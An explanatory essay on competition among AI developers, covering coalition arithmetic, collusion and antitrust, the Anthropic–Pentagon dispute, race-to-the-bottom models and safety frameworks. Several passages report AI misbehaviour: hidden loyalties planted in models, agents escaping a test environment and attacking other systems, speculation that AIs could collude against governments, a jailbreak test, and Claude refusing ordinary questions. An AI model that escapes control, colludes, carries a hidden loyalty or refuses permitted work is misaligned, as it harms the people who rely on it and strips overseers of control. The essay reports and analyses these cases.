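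With more developers, there are also more places where somebody could plant a hidden loyalty in a model, but each loyalty would give that person less power. If an army used only one model, a hidden loyalty in it could give that person control of the whole army. Among five models, the other four could still be used to resist if their operators noticed in time.

### When weaker actors can combine

If one developer behaves badly, the others might share what they know about its methods, back a government's action against it, or refuse to trade with it. They could also penalise anyone who kept dealing with it, which is how small communities enforce their norms. Whether this can work depends first on how strong the others are relative to that developer.

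If power adds, two actors with 35% and 20% of the total have 55% together, and all the weaker actors combined can outweigh the leader only when the leader has less than half. In practice, allies duplicate work, keep secrets from one another and argue about who should pay. In the last column, their joint strength is reduced by a fifth to account for these losses.

| Leader | Second | Third | Weaker two combined | After losing a fifth |
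|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35 | 25 | 60 | 48 |
| 45 | 35 | 20 | 55 | 44 |
| 55 | 30 | 15 | 45 | 36 |

At 45% the leader faces a coalition that is stronger on paper and slightly weaker in practice. If the allies keep a fraction c of their combined strength, the leader's share s has to satisfy

s < c/(1 + c).

With perfect coordination, c is 1 and the limit is 50%. When a fifth is lost, the limit falls to about 44%.

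Crossing the limit changes every actor's power at once. At 45, 35 and 20, any two actors together outweigh the third, so the smallest has as much say over the outcome as the leader. Under the Shapley–Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power, each has one third of the power. At 55, 30 and 15, the leader has all of it, although it has grown by only ten points. Outsiders who want the weaker actors to have a say therefore have to support them before the leader crosses the limit. Once the leader is at 55, the other two would together need to grow by more than a fifth to outweigh it, even if it stood still, and it would be strong enough to stop them.

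The leader can use the same arithmetic. If the split is 45, 35 and 20, it can offer the smallest actor a good deal, and together they would have 65 against the remaining actor's 35. The smallest actor may well accept, since a share of the gains today is more certain than the benefits of a coalition that might fall apart.

Adding up the power of a coalition's members makes sense for money, chips, customers and political influence, but it works poorly for model quality. Two laboratories that each have last year's model can't combine them into this year's model, although they could pool their chips and train it sooner. If a contest depends on whose AI first finds a weakness in the other's computers, a coalition with 60% of the chips could lose to a leader with 40%. Percentages also understate the power of some actors, because a chip supplier with few models of its own could stop the leader's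 growth by refusing to deliver.

### Suppliers, owners and mistakes in common

There are fewer independent checks on a leading developer than there are rivals, because most developers train their models on Nvidia's chips or rent computing from Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle. A shortage or a decision at one supplier can hold back several rivals at once, and a supplier that also develops AI can favour its own models.

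Investments tie the companies together too. In November 2025, Microsoft, already a large shareholder in OpenAI, agreed to invest up to $5 billion in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Google, which competes with Anthropic, also owns part of it and supplies it with chips. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned in a January 2025 report that such partnerships could give cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information about the developers. An investor with money in two rivals also gains less when one takes customers from the other.

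In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI suppliers. Some of them have financial ties to one another, so the list offers less choice than its length suggests. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia backs the startup Reflection, another of the eight. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Oracle rents data centres to OpenAI.

Models from different companies also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even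 when they came from different companies.

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models improve, and that a model used as a judge gives higher marks to models that resemble it. One developer's AI is most useful for catching another's faults when the two fail on different questions, but the most capable models, which are best able to find faults, seem to be making increasingly similar mistakes.

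Test questions are very different from secret loyalties, and nobody has measured whether models from different companies overlook the same dangerous behaviour. Cotra raises the worse possibility that companies training their models in broadly similar ways could all produce AI that wants to escape human control. The systems running two opposing armies might then cooperate against both governments.

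### Collusion and the request for an antitrust exemption

Rivals restrain a leader only while they compete with it, and they may do better by not competing. They can stop competing without signing an agreement. In tacit collusion, each firm keeps its prices high or its terms harsh because it expects the others to do the same and to retaliate if it doesn't.

A textbook model shows why this is easier for a few firms than for many. Suppose that n equal firms share a monopoly's profit of 1 each year. A firm that undercuts the rest takes the whole profit for one year, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. If a firm values next year's profit at a fraction δ of this year's, cooperating is worth 1/(n(1 − δ)) and undercutting is worth 1. Collusion therefore lasts only if

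δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

To keep colluding on price, two firms must each value next year's profit at least half as much as this year's, four firms three quarters as much, and ten firms nine tenths as much. Frontier AI has few firms, and they can see one another's prices, which makes collusion easier. But their products change every few months, which makes it harder, and the steep price cuts that Goldstein and Salib described suggest that they haven't been colluding. A firm that expected to pull permanently ahead would also have no reason to fear retaliation for undercutting its rivals.

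In September 2026 the leading developers openly proposed to cooperate on slowing AI development for safety reasons. In July about 1,200 AI agents had escaped from an OpenAI test environment, and hundreds of them had attacked another company's systems. Anthropic's Dario Amodei cited this in an essay on 12 September that called on the industry to slow down until safety research caught up. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing laboratories could discuss joint limits on the pace of development, and that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

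Agreements between competitors to develop new products more slowly are legally difficult because they look much like agreements to restrict output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, warns that courts could treat them that way under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, and that existing exceptions for joint research give only partial protection. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covers a complaint, filed by 21 September, alleging that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown that could harm their paying subscribers.

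Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, cites a European precedent. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for a cartel with Daimler over technology to clean diesel exhaust. The companies could legally cooperate on the engineering, but they broke the law by agreeing not to compete on cleaning the exhaust better than the rules required. Something similar could happen in AI if developers agreed on a safety standard and quietly agreed not to exceed it.

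Officials from both American parties were unenthusiastic about an antitrust exemption. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad one. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called the bid "moat-digging" and suspected the companies of wanting regulation and an exemption to keep newcomers out. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes his predecessor, Lina Khan, who thought that existing laws dealt with dangerous products. It also quotes Jonathan Kanter, formerly the Justice Department's chief antitrust official, who said that legitimate work on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

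Kanter's point holds for some kinds of cooperation. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, which they distinguished from information about prices, output or strategic plans. On the same basis, developers could share a newly found way of tricking a model. But how fast to develop the next model is a strategic plan, and the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on it. The Justice Department has offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Its approval would reassure a laboratory somewhat, but wouldn't stop a private plaintiff from suing for three times the damage suffered. The companies' uncertainty is therefore genuine, whatever else they hope to gain. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) the question in November.

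Whether an agreement to slow down helps rivals restrain the leader depends more on its design than on whether it has an antitrust exemption. If everyone slows by the same proportion, the leader stays as far ahead as before. If the limit applies only above a level of capability that the leader alone has reached, the others can catch up while it waits. An agreement among four large companies could also include terms that smaller developers can't afford to meet. A government that set the pace by law, after hearing from smaller developers too, would avoid most of the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Amodei's first step, placing independent evaluators inside each company, requires no agreement about output.

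### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 one AI developer refused a powerful customer's terms and its competitors did not. The dispute is the best available test of how rivalry among developers works when the customer, rather than a developer, needs restraining.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military work allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the district court, these limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither see nor stop what the Pentagon did with the model.

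In autumn 2025, during talks about a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Amodei (2026) explained his objections in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government may buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly practical. He thought they might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI was not reliable enough for them. He had offered to help improve its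 reliability.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By an account that the government didn't dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them. He was probably right, since Common Dreams, citing The New York Times, reported that Elon Musk's xAI had already signed and that Google was close to a deal. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, and noted that Hegseth was treating Claude as a danger in the first threat and as essential in the second.

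More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers told the company they had doubts about staying, and it expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue that year.

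OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. It said it shared both of Anthropic's red lines and had added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes some of the agreement's wording, which makes a comparison possible.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement, as amended on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | A ban on mass surveillance, even where the law allows it | A ban on intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws", including with purchased personal data |
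| Autonomous weapons | A ban on lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires a human |
| Other uses | Most lawful uses | "All lawful purposes" |
| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, OpenAI's own filters, use only through the cloud, and cleared OpenAI staff |

OpenAI's restriction on weapons is narrower because it depends on what the law and Pentagon policy require. OpenAI says the contract fixes those requirements as they stood at signing, so a later change wouldn't loosen the terms. Its practical safeguards look stronger than Anthropic's, which had no means of enforcement, and it argues that weapons in the field couldn't run on a model available only through the cloud. But outsiders can't verify most of this. The Intercept (2026) told readers not to expect any proof, and Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called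 the claim about surveillance "misleading at best". The amendment, made three days after the deal and amid this criticism, added the ban on surveillance with purchased data, which had been Amodei's main example.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced its eight suppliers for classified networks: SpaceX (by then the owner of xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. It described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use" and said it wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock". A New York Times report carried by the Miami Herald said that the companies had accepted "any lawful use". But AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* cites a person familiar with one agreement that also called for human oversight of autonomous missions and respect for constitutional rights.

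Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the justification for the designation, also undermined the government's case by emailing Amodei about the contract the day after the formal designation to say "we are very close here". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

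On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case required a malicious motive, but the majority in Washington decided that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act did not. For the majority, it was enough that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. They relied partly on Claude's earlier refusal to answer questions from researchers at a federal agency. Judge Lin had noted that this agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

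The designation therefore still stands. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that one government win was enough to leave contractors who depend on Claude exposed. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Anthropic went public on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion. The next day Michael told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a risk (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

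### Whom the rivalry protected

Competition worked for the Pentagon as economists would expect. Anthropic was at first the only company with a model on classified networks, and the Pentagon did not want one supplier to decide what it could do. Michael told CNBC that relying on any one partner was "irresponsible". Many people who dislike the uses Anthropic refused would still agree that the head of a private company shouldn't have a veto over an elected government's armed forces. If Anthropic had demanded something selfish or dangerous, the alternatives would have been welcome.

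But here the public had an interest in keeping the limits, and rivalry made that harder. A supplier's refusal stops a buyer only if every other capable supplier also refuses. If each supplier independently has an 80% chance of refusing, the buyer is stopped 80% of the time when there is one supplier, 51% when there are three, and 17% when there are eight. More rivals therefore make it more likely that one will agree to take part in a wrong. They also make it more likely that one will expose a wrong, because a search for hidden loyalties, for example, needs only one honest investigator.

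Fewer suppliers wouldn't necessarily have protected the limits either. A government with no other supplier might have carried out its other threat and compelled Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Hegseth had other suppliers, which may be one reason he didn't do this. Nobody has shown that the Pentagon used any company's AI for the purposes Anthropic refused. OpenAI reported that the department regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it.

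Rivalry did help in some ways. Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had many other customers, and most of them stayed. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation and asked it to offer every laboratory the same terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. People could also judge OpenAI's contract by the standard Anthropic had set in refusing, which probably contributed to the amendment on purchased data.

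The companies did not act as a coalition. OpenAI objected to the punishment while it took over the work, and no company made its own contract conditional on Anthropic's treatment. A joint refusal would have been stronger, but competitors who agree to sell to a customer only on common terms risk an antitrust case, and here the customer is the government, which also regulates them and can label them a supply-chain risk. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that the ruling could discourage every developer from setting limits. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their argument that no company can keep a promise of safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

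Eight suppliers under one government can compete hard and still offer the public little protection from that government. A statute could provide protection that their contracts couldn't. If Congress prohibited the government from buying Americans' personal records without a warrant, "all lawful uses" would exclude that kind of surveillance, whichever company the Pentagon chose.

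## What supporting the weaker actor does to safety

A developer with a long lead has time to be careful. If it is eight months ahead of its nearest rival, it can spend six months testing a finished model and still release first. If customers, investors and engineers then help the rival close the gap to three months, the same testing would put the leader three months behind, so it would have to choose between finishing the tests and staying first. This incentive to cut safety work to avoid falling behind a rival is called race pressure, and it is the main drawback of supporting weaker developers.

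A lead gives the leader time, but nothing forces the leader to spend that time on safety, and it might use the time to get further ahead. The length of the lead also depends on the nearest rival anywhere in the world. In early December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public models. If every American runner-up disappeared, an American leader would lead by only about three months, unless something also held back the Chinese developers.

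### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work on AI races starts from. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

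A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by going slightly below s − Δ. It would then win, and its AI would work with a probability of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). So it has no reason to overtake when

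s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or, rearranged, s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to win with an AI that works, so it chooses the highest level of safety that doesn't tempt the second team. That level is Δ/e, where Δ is the lead, or 1 if the lead is larger than e.

For example, with an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If supporters of the second team halve the lead to 0.2, the leader's safety level falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. But cutting a lead from 0.9 to 0.6 does no harm, because the leader needs a lead of only 0.5 to take every precaution. In this model, then, supporting the runner-up adds no risk until the lead drops below that threshold, and adds a lot of risk after that. Supporting a third team makes no difference unless it overtakes the second.

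Enmity (e) matters as much as the lead. If e were 1, a lead of 0.4 would allow a safety level of only 0.4. People who expect the winner to dominate them have good reason to fear it, and the fear that makes them want to balance the leader also makes the race more dangerous. If rivals believed a promise of restraint, e would fall and the same lead would allow a higher safety level.

The next table applies the paper's formulas to a case where µ is 1, so cutting precautions can make up for a large gap in capability.

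| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if no team knows any capability, even its own | Disaster if each team knows only its own | Disaster if every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams, more enmity and more information all worsen the results in every column. The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows a rival is just behind cuts its precautions sharply, whereas a team that knows nothing has to set its precautions for the average case.

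Adding teams can sometimes lower the risk. If µ is 4, capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With an enmity of 0.5 and public capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 12% to 27%. But if each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the most capable of five teams is less likely to be weak than the most capable of two.

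For simplicity, the model assumes that teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to one another, that they are all equally good at safety, and that the contest ends with the first powerful AI. The only harm it counts is accidents, so a team that took every precaution, won, and then ruled everyone else would count as a success, at least from its own point of view.

### What later models change

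*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They compete during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can do the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a laboratory that slows down becomes less likely to win the commercial prize, while most of the safety benefit goes to its rivals.

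| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then adjusted the model so that three laboratories would race at that speed. The absolute figures are therefore not predictions, and the comparisons are more informative. Going from two laboratories to three increases the danger much more than going from four to five, because with four, everyone is already racing as fast as the model allows. Even two racing laboratories are far more dangerous than three that obey a common rule. This suggests that someone worried about safety could do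 more good by getting a rule adopted than by withholding support from the third-placed developer.

Gan also finds that if every laboratory published its discoveries about capabilities immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead by rushing. In practice, laboratories publish late and incompletely, which restores part of the incentive to race, and the model leaves out foreign rivals who would read the same discoveries. Still, the model shows that spreading know-how need not speed everyone up, contrary to the simple story about slack.

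*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Having more firms shifts resources towards speed. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on whether there are more or fewer firms than that number. According to UChicago Harris (2026), a summary from the university where two of the three economists work, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, since each then has enough for both speed and precautions. A public project that put safety first could also make its private rivals more cautious. The effect of support therefore depends partly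 on how the recipient uses it, which a donor could ask about beforehand.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that if one company credibly commits to holding back, its rivals will slow down too. But in Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what else they stand to lose, and by speeding up if it is small. Either way, restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a rule that applies to all of them.

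The most hopeful results come from models in which the firms can observe each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible only when the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. The leader may therefore stop, let the follower catch up, and continue alongside it at the speed of safety research, which Armstrong's teams could not do.

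Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Then two thresholds decide the outcome:

- If the danger from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), two firms that are level can't sustain a safe pace.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, meaning that at least one firm would do better by slowing down.
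- In between, both racing and restraint are possible, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.

With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety research sped up until g was 0.75, they would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, which would make restraint easier to sustain. Funding safety research that every developer can use might therefore offset some of the harm of a closer race. Restraint can still fail if safety research starts too far behind, because the leader would have to wait too long.

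Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, since a firm with hidden models can build a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues reach the seemingly opposite conclusion, that information is dangerous, because teams in their model can only use it to cut precautions. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also use it to catch a rival cheating and respond. Anthropic's most capable internal model, which its competitors can't examine, would be such a secret.

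*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that players race as if the risk did not exist, however large the catastrophe. The catastrophe would hurt all players equally, so it cancels out when each compares its options. This is plausible if each developer expects the others to take the gamble anyway, but less so if one developer's pause can persuade a rival to pause too. These models differ mainly on whether that can happen.

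Followers don't always rush. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents a model in which a firm may hold its product back to see whether a rival's is safe. Releasing too early becomes more likely when the firms' technologies are similar, because if one is safe the other probably is too, which makes being first to market more valuable. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Outside support that helped it catch up could remove its reason for caution.

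Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested some of these ideas on 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps. Unsafe development also paid more immediately, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

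The experiment did not support its preregistered hypotheses. Players took the unsafe option about as often at 90% as at 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, an opponent's unsafe choice raised the odds that a player would choose unsafe in the next round by roughly 80%. The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, being a step further ahead reduced unsafe choices, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Each player's unsafe choices also put only that player at risk. The experiment is better evidence that carelessness spreads between competitors than that the trailing competitor starts it.

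### More projects, more chances of disaster

One argument for having few developers would hold even if none of them felt any race pressure. Every project that builds extremely capable AI might lose control of it, and if a single failure could be catastrophic, each project is another chance for that to happen. If each of n projects independently has a probability p of causing a disaster, the probability of at least one is

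1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 5%, one project gives a 5% risk, four give about 18.5% and ten about 40%.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the projects fail independently. Developers use similar methods, hire from the same pool of people and read the same research, so their outcomes may be correlated. If all their projects would succeed or fail together, ten would be no riskier than one. The middle column below assumes a correlation of 0.5, meaning that half the time all the projects have the same outcome and half the time their outcomes are independent.

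| Projects | Risk if independent | Risk with a correlation of 0.5 | Risk if they all share one fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 7.4% | 5% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 11.8% | 5% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 22.6% | 5% |

When projects' failures are correlated, an extra project adds little risk, but the projects are also poor at catching one another's faults, which makes rivals less useful for restraining a leader. The evidence that capable models increasingly make the same mistakes suggests that an extra developer adds less danger than the first column implies, and also less protection.

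The calculation also treats every disaster as final. When one of several projects fails, some of the others will probably have AI that works, and they might use it to contain the failure. If four independent projects give an 18.5% chance of at least one failure, and the working ones stop the resulting disaster with probability d, the remaining risk is 18.5% × (1 − d). A single project has no rival to contain it, so its risk stays at 5%, and four projects are safer only if d is above about 73%. The threshold is about 50% for two projects and about 87% for ten.

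People who expect defenders to have more resources, more warning and better AI think these success rates are realistic, while those who expect attackers to have a large advantage think they are unachievable. Nobody has measured d. Outsiders seldom choose between one project and ten. If each project carries a 5% risk, keeping a fourth independent project going when three already exist raises the total risk from 14.3% to 18.5%, before counting any help the fourth could give in an emergency.

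### When dangerous abilities spread

A careful weaker developer may still put dangerous abilities in the hands of people who aren't careful. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white or grey, meaning useful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys any civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if making a nuclear explosion had required only some metal, some glass and a source of electricity. Most people would never have wanted to destroy a city, but the few who did could have done so.

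Bostrom argued that a civilisation might need extremely effective policing and global governance to survive such a discovery. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays about keeping ordinary people powerful as AI advances, quotes the most extreme version he considered. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI would check the recordings for suspicious behaviour, and officers would intervene when it found any. This system would prevent one kind of catastrophe but make another possible, because whoever ran it would come close to being a dominant party.

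Opponents of wide access to very powerful AI argue that, without such surveillance, defence would have to succeed against every kind of weapon, because an attacker can choose the one that works best. Suppose there are ten kinds of weapon and a 90% chance that a good defence exists against each. If those chances are independent, there is only a 35% chance that all ten can be stopped. A single offence-dominant technology, meaning one where attacking is cheaper or easier than defending, might be enough for an attacker to succeed.

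Supporters of wide access reply that society's defences improve as well, because everyone else has better AI too. If one person's AI designed a virus, another's could design the cure, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. They argue that threatening the whole world therefore keeps getting harder. Their opponents answer that an attacker could release two viruses at once, and that intercepting missiles has always cost far more than building extra ones.

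The two sides are partly talking about different technologies. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers within hours, but a new vaccine has to go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people, however quickly AI designs it. So it would be reasonable to support a weaker developer whose models are good at finding software flaws, while insisting on strict limits for one whose models are good at designing pathogens.

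When a leading developer's model becomes able to find a new kind of software flaw, defenders with access to that model can repair their systems before a free model can do the same. They have six or seven months, based on the earlier estimate for GLM-5.3. Support that helps followers catch up sooner also gives defenders less time.

To address the problem, Buterin proposes speeding up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. He calls this programme d/acc, where "d" stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic, among other things, and "acc" for acceleration. The Intelligence Curse lists several such technologies. UV lamps in ventilation systems would kill airborne germs, and wastewater tests would detect a new epidemic early. AI could rewrite old, insecure software or prove mathematically that a program is free of certain kinds of flaw. None of these would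 work perfectly, but an attack would have to get through all of them.

Some of the programme still depends on central authority. Under the proposals in the same essays, governments would make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers, and would pay for defensive projects on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into production. The essays also give supporters of weaker developers a selfish reason to care about accidents. After a disaster, frightened governments would probably put AI under a single authority, so one reckless small developer could bring about the concentration of power that its supporters wanted to prevent.

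There is already some evidence of how people misuse open-weight models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware, probably Russian, that used one of Alibaba's open models to write commands for the computers it had infected. That September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's most secure model with a common technique for getting round safeguards. The model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. The American government has an interest in making Chinese models look bad, but the gap is very large.

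Closed models don't prevent misuse either. In the same month, Anthropic detected what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic closed the accounts and warned the victims, but a developer can't recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

### What competition has done to safety practice

The companies' safety frameworks show competition both helping and hurting safety. These frameworks set out what a developer will do as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within eight months. Anthropic had hoped for this kind of imitation, which its staff call a race to the top.

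Later revisions instead made companies' safety commitments depend on their rivals. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly and judges that the overall risk won't rise much. In February 2026 Time reported that Anthropic had dropped its original promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The new policy turns the argument about slack into a company rule, since Anthropic would delay development only if it considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe significant. A company might also cite its rivals as an excuse for something it wanted to do anyway, and outsiders can't easily tell when that is happening.

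Testing also seems to have become more hurried. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to look for dangers in new models, whereas one tester had six months with GPT-4. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient, which could explain part of the change. A month earlier, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before publishing the usual safety report. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI after Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and he moved people from other products to work on improving ChatGPT. The code red is clear evidence that a close rival makes a leader hurry, but it doesn't show that OpenAI skipped any safety tests.

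Rivals have also scrutinised each other in ways that a single developer could not. In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, researchers from both companies publicly criticised it, including Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI. xAI published a report the following month. All of this was voluntary, so a company under more pressure could stop.

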